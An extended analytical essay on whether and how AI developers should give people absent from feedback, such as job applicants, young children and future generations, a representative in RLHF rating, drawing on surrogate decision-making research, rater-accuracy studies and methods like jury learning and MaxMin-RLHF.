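The second premise is true of some uses of AI and not of others. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), on assistants that act for their users, gives the example of a botched dinner reservation, which harms only the user. But if such assistants become far better than people at securing apartment leases, everyone without an assistant is at a disadvantage. Advice about a CV, a custody plan or a sea wall also affects people other than the user.

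Even there, feedback is only one influence on an answer. The employer can ask for a blunt summary, and the developer's instructions may have told raters what to prefer. If raters only extend the developer's judgment, in Coyne's sense, then the developer has already decided how the assistant treats applicants, and a representative would do more good working with the people who write the instructions than among the raters. The premise is strongest where instructions are vague. Gabriel and colleagues warn that raters' preferences may then shape how a model behaves toward people quite unlike them, especially when the company uses the same model around the world.

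The training loss supports the third premise, because people who supply no comparisons add nothing to it. A reward model fitted to an unrepresentative group of contractors therefore doesn't capture society's preferences, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

One objection is that raters already care about other people. OpenAI's participants took the women's side against the manager who didn't want to hire them. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reports a review of 80 research papers on AI projects that involved stakeholders, and interviews with 12 of the papers' authors. One interviewee had asked people to make pairwise comparisons for a system that allocates resources, and many of them ended up with very different priorities. Someone who at first thought only about access close to home might start to consider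 poverty and income elsewhere. This is one researcher's recollection, but it suggests that making comparisons can itself draw attention to other people.

Raters can care less about the applicant than she does and still favour the fairer system. In the numerical example, the employer switches to that system once the weight on fairness passes 1, half the weight the applicant gives it. If the raters' concern reaches that level, the utilitarian has nothing left to correct. How often it does is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a good deal between the CV and sea wall cases.

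Aggregation can also weaken this concern. Gabriel and colleagues note that combining raters' preferences may introduce majoritarian effects. Suppose a third of raters would choose the summary that is fair to the applicant. If a developer gives each comparison to three raters and keeps the majority's pick, the fair summary is chosen about 26 per cent of the time, and with nine raters about 14 per cent. The reward model then gives fairness less weight than the raters do.

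On the fairness version, the raters' kindness to the applicant wouldn't be enough even if it survived aggregation, because the applicant would have nobody to complain to when it failed. So the third premise should say that absent parties have no weight *of their own*. It is then true of all three cases, though a utilitarian has no particular reason to object to that lack of weight.

### When a developer could simply ask

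The fourth premise doesn't distinguish the applicant, whom developers could consult, from people born after 2100, whom nobody can. Conitzer and colleagues suggest several ways of involving people like her. A developer could draw a representative sample, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders vote for representatives. It could also let people hand their feedback rights to someone they trust, who could then pass them on. An applicant who hands her rights to a careers adviser has chosen her own representative, which is much better for her than having the developer pick one.

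Developers may still prefer a proxy to the people affected, because it is quicker. Delgado and colleagues found that project teams used three kinds. Some recruited people who worked with the affected group or resembled its members. Others had user research specialists speak with stakeholders and report back to the engineers. In the third kind, people trained a model on their preferences, and the model voted on their behalf.

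Interviewees mostly cited time and money. One said the team had decided to "start with the people we could easily contact", and admitted that those left out were the people the project was supposed to benefit. Another recruited colleagues who could "sometimes represent the group", but conceded that employees of a technology company may be unusual in their own ways. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* describes someone in a similar position to those colleagues, the only Black person in a room, whom everyone else treats as speaking for all Black people.

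Each kind of proxy can fail differently. A stand-in from the right group may still want different things from most of it, and selection tends to miss the group's more marginalised members. A mediator may amplify some voices and leave out others. A model of someone's preferences becomes outdated as the person changes their mind. Delgado and colleagues infer these risks from the projects and from older research on participation. They didn't measure how often proxies misrepresented people's preferences, so the survey is better evidence of why teams use proxies than of how much harm proxies do.

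Some interviewees thought any participation was better than none, and one defended two-hour sessions on those grounds. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because token participation can strengthen the people who already hold power and crowd out more meaningful participation. Hiring an employment lawyer in the applicants' place could crowd it out in the same way.

*The Problem of Speaking for Others* (Alcoff, 1991) raises an older objection to the whole practice. It asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged, and by what criteria. The German edition, *Das Problem, für andere zu sprechen*, sets out two concerns behind the question. The first is that a speaker's social position affects what they say, so a difference in position between the speaker and the people spoken for is a source of error. An employment lawyer may know the law on CV gaps thoroughly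 and still describe the gaps as a risk to be managed, when applicants mind having to account for two years spent nursing a parent. The second is that the practice can be dangerous in itself when privileged people speak for less privileged ones.

This objection is strong against representatives for people who could speak for themselves, but weaker where the alternative is silence. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees said that children in a public-sector project were stakeholders but "they don't have any agency", because the law doesn't let them make decisions. In an education project, teachers played the part of children to help design how a robot would behave toward children. A teacher's idea of a child is a poor substitute for a child, and designers can watch how children react to a robot. But they couldn't learn what a four-year-old thinks of a custody plan by watching.

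So the premise needs a condition. A developer may appoint a representative for people it cannot consult, or for people it also consults, but failing to consult people it could have reached doesn't justify appointing one.

### Representatives or written limits

Even where consultation is impossible, the developer could, instead of appointing a representative, write down what the assistant must not do to other people and train it to comply. Gabriel and colleagues argue that there must at least be limits on what users can get AI systems to do to others, and they count an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours the user at society's expense. They note that several commentators rely, more or less openly, on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which would let people use AI as they wish so long as they don't use it to harm others.

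A written limit has advantages over a person. It applies to every answer, including those that affect groups nobody thought to represent. Fatigue and political leanings don't change it, though they might affect whoever applies it. If the developer publishes it, outsiders can check the assistant against it. This is probably enough for clear cases. For example, a developer doesn't need an advocate for job applicants to establish that an assistant shouldn't help an employer break discrimination law.

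The cases in this argument are less clear. The CV gap is real, the employer has a legitimate interest in it, and mentioning it may keep the applicant from getting the job. A rule against harming third parties doesn't determine whether writing "two-year gap, possible concern" counts as a harm. Gabriel and colleagues similarly criticize the well-known guidelines that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless, because they don't cover what to do when helping one person harms another. An assistant also can't be strictly impartial, since being an assistant involves some partiality toward the user, so somebody has to decide how much partiality is too much.

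Mill's principle has a gap in the sea wall case. Gabriel and colleagues define harm as injuring particular people or setting back interests in which they have rights. The granddaughter whose house floods in 2150 may not count, for the reasons Parfit gave. A useful rule would have to work without identifying victims, for example by requiring any advice on a sea wall to state how long each design will last and what happens when it fails.

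Gabriel and colleagues say that the principles developers use are often not transparent and reflect private decisions. They would like the principles to come from fair public deliberation. But four-year-olds and people born after 2100 can't take part in that deliberation, so the people missing from feedback would also be missing when the principles are written. They would still need a representative, and moving from feedback to principles mainly changes where.

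Goodin reaches a similar position from the other direction. He accepts guardians for people who can't act for themselves, and thinks they work when they are close to the person, because closeness brings both knowledge and the will to act on it. But closeness fades quickly over generations. In Goodin's illustration, if a person and each of their descendants have two children, the tenth generation, three hundred years later, has 1,024 people (Goodin gives 256, which is eight doublings), and no one can feel a parent's concern for all of them. For the distant future he therefore prefers duties written into law, with a commissioner who can complain when the state breaks them. The commissioner's job is to see that future people get what they are owed under the law, which doesn't require guessing what they want.

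Tännsjö also suggests that if a decision can't include everyone it affects, including only some may create a bias in their favour, and it might be better to include none. Giving job applicants a representative could leave tenants and patients further behind. But feedback already includes some of the people affected, namely raters and users, so the objection applies at least as much to the present arrangement. Tännsjö's point is a reason to be careful about which absent parties get a representative first.

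None of these works compares a representative with a written limit on the same set of answers, and the result would also depend on how accurately a representative can judge for someone else. For now, the fifth premise rests on argument, which supports using representatives and written limits together.

### What follows for each case

The argument holds for the job applicant until the fourth premise. She has a claim to consideration and no weight of her own in the feedback, but a developer can recruit people like her, and should do so before turning to a representative. A representative could still be useful to examine summaries that applicants never see, or to speak for applicants who have chosen one.

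The case for a representative is strongest for the four-year-old. The child exists, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise. Consulting the child can't replace a representative, and a general rule about harm is no help in choosing between two tolerable plans. But the right person is hard to find. Goodin would normally trust parents with the job, but here the parents are in dispute, and one of them is typing the question. Goodin's hunch that grandparents make more disinterested guardians is unlikely to hold in a separation. The representative should therefore come from outside the family, which means giving up some of the closeness that makes guardians reliable.

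For people born after 2100, the argument best supports a written duty to consider the long term, along with someone whose job is to object when answers about sea walls ignore it. This is narrower than a trustee who rates answers as those people would. The fairness version of the argument is hard to defend unless it requires only a minimum level of welfare. The utilitarian version gives their welfare great weight, but it requires good forecasts, which a hydrologist can supply without claiming to speak for anyone.

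## Whether a representative should follow wishes, interests or fixed standards

A representative comparing two answers has to decide how to judge them. They could ask which answer the absent party would choose, which is better for that party, or which respects a list of interests written beforehand. Each standard requires different knowledge, and so far researchers have mostly tested how well people apply the first.

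### Three standards and the knowledge they need

Substituted judgment is the standard for most medical decisions on behalf of patients who can't decide for themselves. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, explain it with a comatose patient who may need dialysis. The surrogate, usually a relative, should try to work out what the patient would have decided, setting aside both what the surrogate would want in that situation and what the surrogate thinks is good for the patient. To apply the standard well, a representative needs to know the person's values and how that person would apply them to a situation the two may never have discussed.

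Under the best-interests standard, a representative chooses what would be best for the person, even if the person would choose something else. This is the usual standard for court-appointed guardians of children. To apply it, the representative needs to know what each option will lead to and have some view of what makes a life go well. Research can help predict the consequences, but it can't determine how much a child's contentment this year should count against the child's independence at twenty.

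A fixed list of standards relieves the representative of most of the hard judgments. Someone lists the interests that no answer may damage, such as physical safety or not being falsely described, and the representative checks each answer against the list. The representative only has to understand the entries and know the facts of the case. Whoever writes the list has to make the hard judgments in advance, without seeing the cases.

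### Where the standards conflict

Suppose the assistant could close the gap in the applicant's CV by inventing eighteen months of freelance consulting, and the applicant, tired of rejections, would like it to. Under substituted judgment, her representative should seemingly choose the invented version. Under a best-interests standard, the representative should probably choose the honest one, because an employer who checks references may withdraw the offer. But that reason depends on her being caught, and if the lie were safe, it might be in her best interests too. A list of her protected interests wouldn't necessarily rule it out either, since the lie deceives the employer and cheats the other candidates, and the list exists to protect only her.

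None of these standards reliably produces honesty when a representative applies it to only one party. Honesty has to come from a rule that binds every representative, or from the developer, who can refuse to allow a lie even after learning that applicants would like it.

A representative using substituted judgment should ask which way of treating gaps the applicant would choose for everyone, because feedback on her summary also shapes the summaries of other applicants' CVs, including her competitors'. Asking this also reduces the conflict, since an applicant who wants an exception for herself may not want an assistant that invents jobs for everyone.

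Unlike a comatose patient, who once had adult opinions about medical treatment, the four-year-old has never had adult opinions about anything. The representative could try to predict what the child will think at eighteen, but the plan that the parents adopted will have partly shaped the eighteen-year-old, who may approve of it for that reason. Following the child's present wishes may mean ignoring the child's interests, for example if the child begs to live with the parent who has the dog and that parent works nights. A list of fixed standards might require a safe place to sleep, regular contact with both parents and no exposure to violence. The representative could use it to exclude some plans, but not to choose between two that both met it.

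For people born after 2100, the conflict is between best interests and the list. Following a list that protects dry homes and drinkable water requires very little knowledge of the future. Judging best interests requires much more, including knowing whether anyone will still want to live on that stretch of coast. If the sea will make the district uninhabitable whatever the city builds, moving it inland would do those people more good than a stronger wall, but a representative whose list requires flood protection might insist on the wall anyway.

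### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

Medicine has tested substituted judgment for decades, under conditions more favourable than any AI developer could offer. The surrogates are mostly close relatives or people the patient chose, and they care a great deal about the decision.

To test how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, researchers describe a situation to the patient, such as a coma after a stroke, and ask which treatments the patient would want. They separately ask the surrogate to predict the patient's answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with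 the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't.

Later evidence hasn't changed the figure much. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review covering people with dementia and other cognitive impairments, gives a median agreement of 71 per cent, with studies ranging from 33 to 100. But the review complicates the finding about discussion. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, accuracy was 29 per cent higher on average where the two had talked beforehand, and in a 1997 study surrogates improved after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. However, *I Wish I Knew* cites work in which earlier conversations made surrogates less likely to answer "don't know" without making them clearly more accurate. If that is right, talking to the people they represent can increase representatives' confidence more than their knowledge, which is worrying for any scheme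 that relies on representatives to report how sure they are.

Percentages of this kind can also flatter the surrogate. A study of stroke care that shares the 2006 review's main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. The surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so somebody who had never met any of them and said "yes" every time would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

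$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each side says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here $p_e$ is about 0.951, so the 96 per cent shrinks to a kappa of 0.18. When the alternative to the drug was a place in a clinical trial with a changing design, which divided the patients, kappa was −0.02.

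Surrogates may therefore mostly know what people in general want. Shalowitz and colleagues tested this possibility in their 2007 paper. They used opinion surveys to build a single rule, which predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent. The comparison is rough because these scenarios were easier than the rest, and many described the patient's chances only as "unlikely" or something similar, so the researchers had to decide how the rule applied. The rule is also wrong for every patient who disagrees with the majority. Still, years of knowing the patient gave the surrogates no measurable advantage over a rule based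 on surveys. This suggests that a developer should pay to survey a good sample of job applicants before it looks for one exceptionally perceptive spokesperson.

Expertise does not obviously solve this problem. Shalowitz and colleagues report that several studies found physicians even less accurate than surrogates at predicting what patients want. A professional may be better at judging what is good for a patient, but these studies didn't test that.

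The reasons surrogates go wrong are less clear. One explanation is projection, in which people fill gaps in their knowledge of someone else with their own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. It suggests that differences in how much risk the two would accept may explain some errors. Another explanation is that surrogates decide by a standard other than what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review in which relatives predicted more accurately when researchers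 specifically told them to use substituted judgment.

Some surrogates openly reject the standard of choosing what the patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. They were asked about software that would predict a patient's wishes from data on similar patients. Twenty-one liked the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use it, because they had decided by the patient's best interests and a prediction of wishes was irrelevant. A developer that instructs representatives to "choose what the applicant would choose" should expect some of them to decide by the applicant's best interests instead.

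### How well raters judge for other groups

The closest experiments in AI feedback ask raters what a different group of people would find offensive. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, took 2,310 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. About 750 American raters, split fairly evenly between Democrats, Republicans and independents, said whether comments offended them and how offensive the other two groups would find them. Twenty raters saw each comment, normally including at least six from each group. The researchers then compared each group's predictions about another group with that group's own ratings.

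On a general selection of 1,110 comments, the kappas ran from 0.35 to 0.46, so raters predicted one another considerably better than chance. They lost nearly all of that ability on the subjects the groups cared about most, with kappas from −0.05 to 0.18 on 600 comments about abortion and from −0.04 to 0.04 on 600 about guns.

More alarmingly, independents and Republicans agreed fairly well with each other (a kappa of 0.57) when they guessed which abortion comments would offend Democrats, but their guesses matched what Democrats found offensive no better than chance. The independents scored 0.00 and the Republicans −0.05. A developer that checked its representatives by seeing whether they agreed with one another would have missed this error.

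Part of the apparent error is noise in the verdicts the raters were trying to predict, since a group's verdict on a comment could rest on as few as six people. On guns, the groups' verdicts about what offended *themselves* hardly agreed either, which suggests that something besides misunderstanding lowered the numbers. The raters also worked fast, taking a median of 23 minutes over 30 comments. Better-paid representatives with more time might do better, but Weerasooriya and colleagues didn't test that.

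Members of the affected group may judge more accurately than outsiders do. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, among them Muslims, women, and Asian and Black people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group. The two sides disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts. *ModelCitizens* treats the members' answers as correct. By that standard, outsiders more often saw toxicity that members didn't than missed toxicity that members saw, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews. For posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed toxicity. So a developer couldn't correct outsiders' ratings for every group with a single rule such as "assume outsiders underestimate".

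The 27.5 per cent somewhat overstates the gap, since three members of a group might also disagree with another three. Raters agreed only moderately within each group's posts, at 0.30 to 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Group membership may also matter less when the task is to understand an individual. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), readers tried to name the emotions that the writers of posts had reported feeling. Readers from the writer's own group identified a median of only 60 per cent of those emotions, and outsiders identified 56 per cent. The share of guesses that were correct didn't differ significantly between the two.

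A rater's beliefs can affect their judgments, as can the group they belong to. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that raters who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Both errors went against Black people. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women rated AI-generated images as more harmful than men did, both to themselves and to others. The women may have been projecting, or people who have experienced a harm may be quicker to recognise it on someone else's behalf.

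### Estimating a group's opinion, with people or with models

A yes-or-no guess about a group's view ignores disagreement within the group. Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, asked for a percentage instead. To establish what share of women and of men found each of 120 online comments toxic, they had 546 people rate the comments, with at least 50 of each sex rating every comment. Then 258 new participants estimated those shares. The estimates varied less from person to person than single yes-or-no answers did, but they were more biased, and where both kinds of answer cost the same it was usually better to ask members of the group. Estimates by outsiders became worthwhile when members were expensive to reach and money was short. They improved when participants estimated the views of both sexes side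 by side. The best results under a limited budget came from many cheap estimates by outsiders, corrected with a few direct answers from the group.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, used the same comments, added 97 non-binary participants, and put language models to the same test. A single estimate from a large OpenAI model came closer to the true share than a single human estimate, even one from a member of the group. For women's opinions, it was about as good as averaging the direct answers of three to five women. This is a modest result, because one person's yes or no is a very crude measure of a percentage. If 60 per cent of women object to a comment, an average of three to five answers will typically be off by 22 to 28 points. Still, a developer planning to hire one or two people to represent a large, well-documented group might learn more about that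 group's average opinion from a model.

The models did worse as groups became smaller or more specific. On a second dataset of conversations, one model's error rose steadily as the researchers narrowed the target group, and it was generally higher for minorities. Human estimators were also better than most of the models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Absent parties are often groups about which a model has little information. The researchers could score the models only because members of these groups had rated the comments themselves, and people born after 2100 can't provide such ratings.

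Letting the models reason before answering often made them worse at estimating what the group would say. Amin and colleagues read the reasoning and found that the models tended to switch to checking whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. In effect, they replaced substituted judgment with a fixed standard, much as some relatives start deciding by the patient's welfare instead of the patient's wishes.

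Both human and machine errors can survive averaging. Write $\mu$ for the bias that estimators share, $V$ for how much their remaining errors vary, and $\gamma$ for how strongly those errors are correlated. Amin and colleagues show that the average of $k$ estimates has an expected squared error of

$$\mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

and only the last term falls as $k$ grows. Suppose raters put the share of applicants who would object to a summary 15 points too low on average, their remaining errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correlation is 0.25. One rater's estimate is then typically off by 25 points. Ten raters bring that down to about 19, and a thousand only to 18. With no shared bias and no correlation, ten would have brought it down to about 6. The human participants in the experiment did share a bias: they systematically underestimated how many members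 of the target group would object.

### How accurate a representative has to be

A representative who is right two-thirds of the time could be useful or harmful, depending on the stakes. Suppose an answer benefits users by 3 in total, but in half of cases also harms an absent party by 5. Rejecting the answer yields 0. Always giving it yields −2 in those cases and 3 in the rest, an average of 0.5.

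Now add a representative who tells harmful cases from harmless ones with accuracy $q$, and blocks the answer on detecting harm. In a harmful case the answer slips through with probability $1-q$ and yields −2. In a harmless case it goes through with probability $q$ and yields 3. The average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)(-2)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,(3) = 2.5q-1$$

which exceeds 0.5 only if $q$ is above 0.6. A perfect representative would yield 1.5. One with the 68 per cent accuracy of medical surrogates would yield 0.7, a fifth of the possible improvement.

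The threshold depends heavily on the sizes of the gain and loss and on how often harm occurs. When harm occurs in half of cases, the threshold is the users' gain divided by the absent party's loss, here 3/5. If the loss is 4 instead of 5, the representative must be right more than 75 per cent of the time, and one who is right 68 per cent of the time does more damage than having no representative. If the loss is 5 but occurs in only one case in ten, the threshold rises to about 93 per cent, because most of the representative's mistakes are then harmless answers wrongly blocked. Representatives are therefore most useful where someone has already selected answers that quite often do serious harm.

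So far the two errors, missing a harmful summary and objecting to a harmless one, have been equally common. A representative who projects their own views will tend to make one kind. Somebody who has never been out of work may see nothing wrong with "two-year gap, possible concern" and detect only 40 per cent of harmful summaries, while accepting 96 per cent of harmless ones. Somebody still angry about their own rejections may detect 96 per cent of harmful summaries but accept only 40 per cent of harmless ones. Both are right 68 per cent of the time. In the table, a panel of nine decides by majority, and its members' errors are independent apart from their shared tendency towards one kind.

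| Who decides | Average total value | Average loss to the absent party |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the answer always goes out | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| One representative, errors in both directions | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Nine, errors in both directions | 1.19 | 0.31 |
| One who tends to miss harm | 0.84 | 1.50 |
| Nine who tend to miss harm | 0.77 | 1.83 |
| One who tends to see harm everywhere | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Nine who tend to see harm everywhere | 0.40 | 0.00 |

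Adding people helps greatly when they err in both directions, since the majority is right about 87 per cent of the time, but it makes decisions worse when they all lean the same way. Members who tend to miss harm each catch 40 per cent of it, but five of the nine must catch it, which happens only 27 per cent of the time. Nine people who tend to see harm where there is none do more damage overall than having no representative. A developer that recruited all its representatives from one profession or campaign group could easily end up in one of the last two pairs of rows.

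The ranking of representatives also differs between the columns. A representative who tends to miss harm produces more total value than one with balanced errors, because with these numbers blocking a harmless answer loses 3 and missing a harm loses only 2. The absent party would much prefer the balanced representative, or one who tends to see harm where there is none. So a utilitarian and someone arguing from fairness could choose different representatives based on the same error rates.

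This arithmetic assumes that somebody can find out $q$ and the direction of the errors. With substituted judgment for job applicants, that is fairly easy, since a few dozen direct answers from applicants would reveal a lean and allow the kind of correction Duan and colleagues found most effective. Judgments of best interests have no direct answers to be checked against. Whether a custody plan was good for the child may become clearer after ten years, but even then nobody will have seen the other plan tried. A fixed list is easier to check, because two people can read the same advice about a sea wall and agree on whether it states how long each design will last. Their agreement shows that they apply the list consistently, but not that the list contains the right things, just as the outsiders' close agreement about Democrats didn't show that they were right.

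## Giving absent parties a share of the ratings

A representative who judges well enough to be useful still needs a way to affect training. The developer can give the representative a reserved seat among the raters, count each of the representative's ratings several times, or set a harm floor, which limits how badly the finished system may leave the absent party however much others gain. Existing methods could support all three, but they were designed to protect raters who are outvoted by a majority. An absent party hasn't rated anything, so a representative would have to supply the ratings these methods need.

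### Seats on a jury

The existing method closest to a reserved seat comes from software that detects toxic comments. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used a dataset in which five people had rated each of 107,620 social media comments. They trained a model to predict how any of the 17,280 raters would rate a new comment. The software's user then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The software draws many juries that fit, predicts every member's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median jury's verdict.

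The makeup of a jury can change with the subject. In the researchers' example, a news site gives four jury seats to women when an article is about women's issues, and to members of another group when an article is about that group. The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. Non-White people's share of the seats on these juries was 2.9 times their share of the dataset, and non-binary people's was 31.5 times. The new juries changed 14 per cent of the verdicts.

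Every juror has to come from the dataset, and the software rejects any group with too few raters. A developer could meet this condition for job applicants by recruiting some as raters and recording that they are looking for work. No four-year-old can rate custody advice, so the child's seat would go to someone like a child psychologist, and the model would predict how the psychologist would rate answers they had never read. Those predictions would add their own errors to the psychologist's. Gordon and colleagues' predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4.

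If seats depend on the subject, somebody also has to notice whom each question affects. A request to summarise a CV plainly affects an applicant. A question about grades of concrete could affect people born after 2100, but it might go to raters as a routine engineering query without anyone thinking to seat a representative for them.

Conitzer and colleagues propose putting a jury inside RLHF. Several people would rank the possible answers to each prompt, and a stated voting rule would combine their rankings before the developer fits a reward model. Jurors could be chosen by sampling, election or delegation, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest for raters. Applicants could take part in all of these, but a four-year-old can't vote or delegate, so the "dedicated others" mentioned in their footnote would have to take the child's seat. They don't say how many seats should go to people who need representatives.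 Allocating seats by population would work poorly because far more people may be born after 2100 than are alive today. Representatives of those future people would then provide most of the ratings on every prompt, including requests for recipes.

Another version of the proposal replaces the jury with a model that predicts ratings from a rater's characteristics. The developer would average its predictions over a large set of profiles that match everyone the system affects. The developer could easily add a profile of a four-year-old, but Conitzer and colleagues expect such a model to work only for evaluators who resemble those in its training data, and that data contains no ratings from four-year-olds. The model would still produce a rating for the child, but nobody could check whether it was accurate.

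### What five seats in a hundred achieve

How much absent parties gain from a share of the ratings depends on how training handles disagreement among raters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Zachary Wojtowicz and three co-authors, August 2026) analyses this in a simplified model. The model assumes that each person's preference is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the finished system receives the same mix of queries that the raters saw. Under these assumptions, pooled RLHF has the same overall effect on everyone's welfare as a system that picks one rater at random for each query and gives the answer that rater would choose.

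Suppose 100 people compare two summaries of the applicant's CV. All 95 ordinary raters pick A, which flags the gap as a concern, and five representatives of applicants pick B, which mentions it without comment. A random draw gives A 95 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula leads to the same place, because the fitted scores have to give A a 95 per cent chance:

$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{95}{5}=\ln 19\approx 2.94$$

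The last step of training turns this gap into behaviour. For the objective with penalty coefficient $\beta$, the best possible system has the odds

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

If the earlier model was equally likely to write either summary and $\beta$ is 1, the odds are 19 to 1, and one applicant in twenty gets summary B. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds become 19 squared, or 361 to 1, and summary A appears about 99.7 per cent of the time. So a developer can give absent parties their seats during rating and then, perhaps without realising it, remove nearly all of the seats' effect by choosing a lower penalty.

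The table repeats the calculation for larger blocks of seats, again assuming that all the representatives pick B and everyone else picks A.

| Representatives among 100 raters | B's share of answers, β = 1 | B's share of answers, β = 0.5 | Weight per representative needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.3% | 19 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.2% | 9 |
| 20 | 20% | 5.9% | 4 |
| 40 | 40% | 30.8% | 1.5 |
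| 50 | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Five seats have even less effect if the developer takes a majority vote on each comparison before fitting the reward model. The representatives then change the result only when 45, 46 or 47 of the 95 ordinary raters want B. With 45 they produce a tie, and with 46 or 47 they make B win.

The developer could get more out of the same number of representatives by assigning them to queries that affect the people they represent. The random draw in the model can use a different pool for each query, so representatives of applicants could skip questions about recipes and take half the places on questions about CVs.

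The size of each person's gain or loss also has little effect on a lottery among raters. Suppose 95 users would each gain 0.1 from getting summary A rather than summary B, while five applicants would each lose 5. B is then better by 15.5 in total. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, however slightly, A still appears 95 per cent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a lottery of this kind can lose almost all the welfare that the best system would achieve, and that the worst cases arise when a few people care a great deal and a large majority cares a little in the other direction. This pattern didn't generally arise in the four datasets they studied. It seems more likely with absent parties, since a user may save a minute by reading a blunt summary that loses the applicant an interview.

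### Counting a representative's ratings more than once

If each of the five representatives has a weight of 19, they count as 95 people and produce a tie. This costs less than recruiting ninety more representatives, but it makes the result depend heavily on the judgment of five people. If each representative correctly picks B only 68 per cent of the time, the average accuracy of medical surrogates, the weight needed for an average tie rises from 19 to about 53. At that weight, one representative changing their pick moves B's chance by about 15 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for an ordinary rater.

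Extra weight also violates anonymity, the usual democratic rule that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues think AI feedback might justify an exception, because some raters have more experience than others and some influence one another. Those reasons concern the quality of a rater's judgment, so a representative's extra weight would need a different justification, such as the number of people represented or how much they stand to lose.

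Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that even if the developer chooses how much each rater counts on each query, the resulting score gap has to lie between the gaps of the raters who favour A most and least. Suppose every rater prefers the advice to build the cheaper sea wall, by anything from 0.5 to 2 points. Reweighting can reduce the overall gap to 0.5, but the advice to build the stronger wall can't win unless at least one rater prefers it.

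Representatives with seats or weights also have a reason to exaggerate. A representative who thinks B is slightly better for the applicant might, if candid, pick it 73 per cent of the time across similar comparisons, but picking it every time would help the applicant more. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model of pooled RLHF, raters always gain by overstating a preference as long as they choose with some hesitation. Ordinary raters have the same incentive, but a representative may see exaggerating as part of the job.

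A developer that collects numerical ratings could discourage exaggeration by using the median instead of the average. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two raters give an answer 6 out of 10, and a third, who thinks it deserves 3, gives it 0. The exaggeration lowers the average from 5 to 4 but leaves the median at 6. But an honest 3 would also have left the median at 6, so if the third rater represents the four-year-old, using the median prevents the child's interests from affecting the result.

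### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to protect outnumbered raters without choosing weights for them. Their method sorts raters into groups by the pattern of their picks and fits a separate reward model to each group. In every round of training, it finds the group whose reward model scores the current system lowest and adjusts the system in that group's favour. Group size does not affect the objective.

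They tested it with GPT-4 playing two groups of raters who had different tastes. With equal numbers, a single reward model correctly predicted one group's choices 70.4 per cent of the time. This fell to 48.8 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, when that group was outnumbered two to one, and to 42 per cent at ten to one. After worst-off training, the system's answers beat the original model's in 60 per cent of comparisons judged by that group's taste, against 52 per cent after ordinary training with equal numbers and 45 per cent at ten to one. The other group also did slightly better under worst-off training. GPT-4 judged the comparisons too, on only 50 prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence of how real people would fare.

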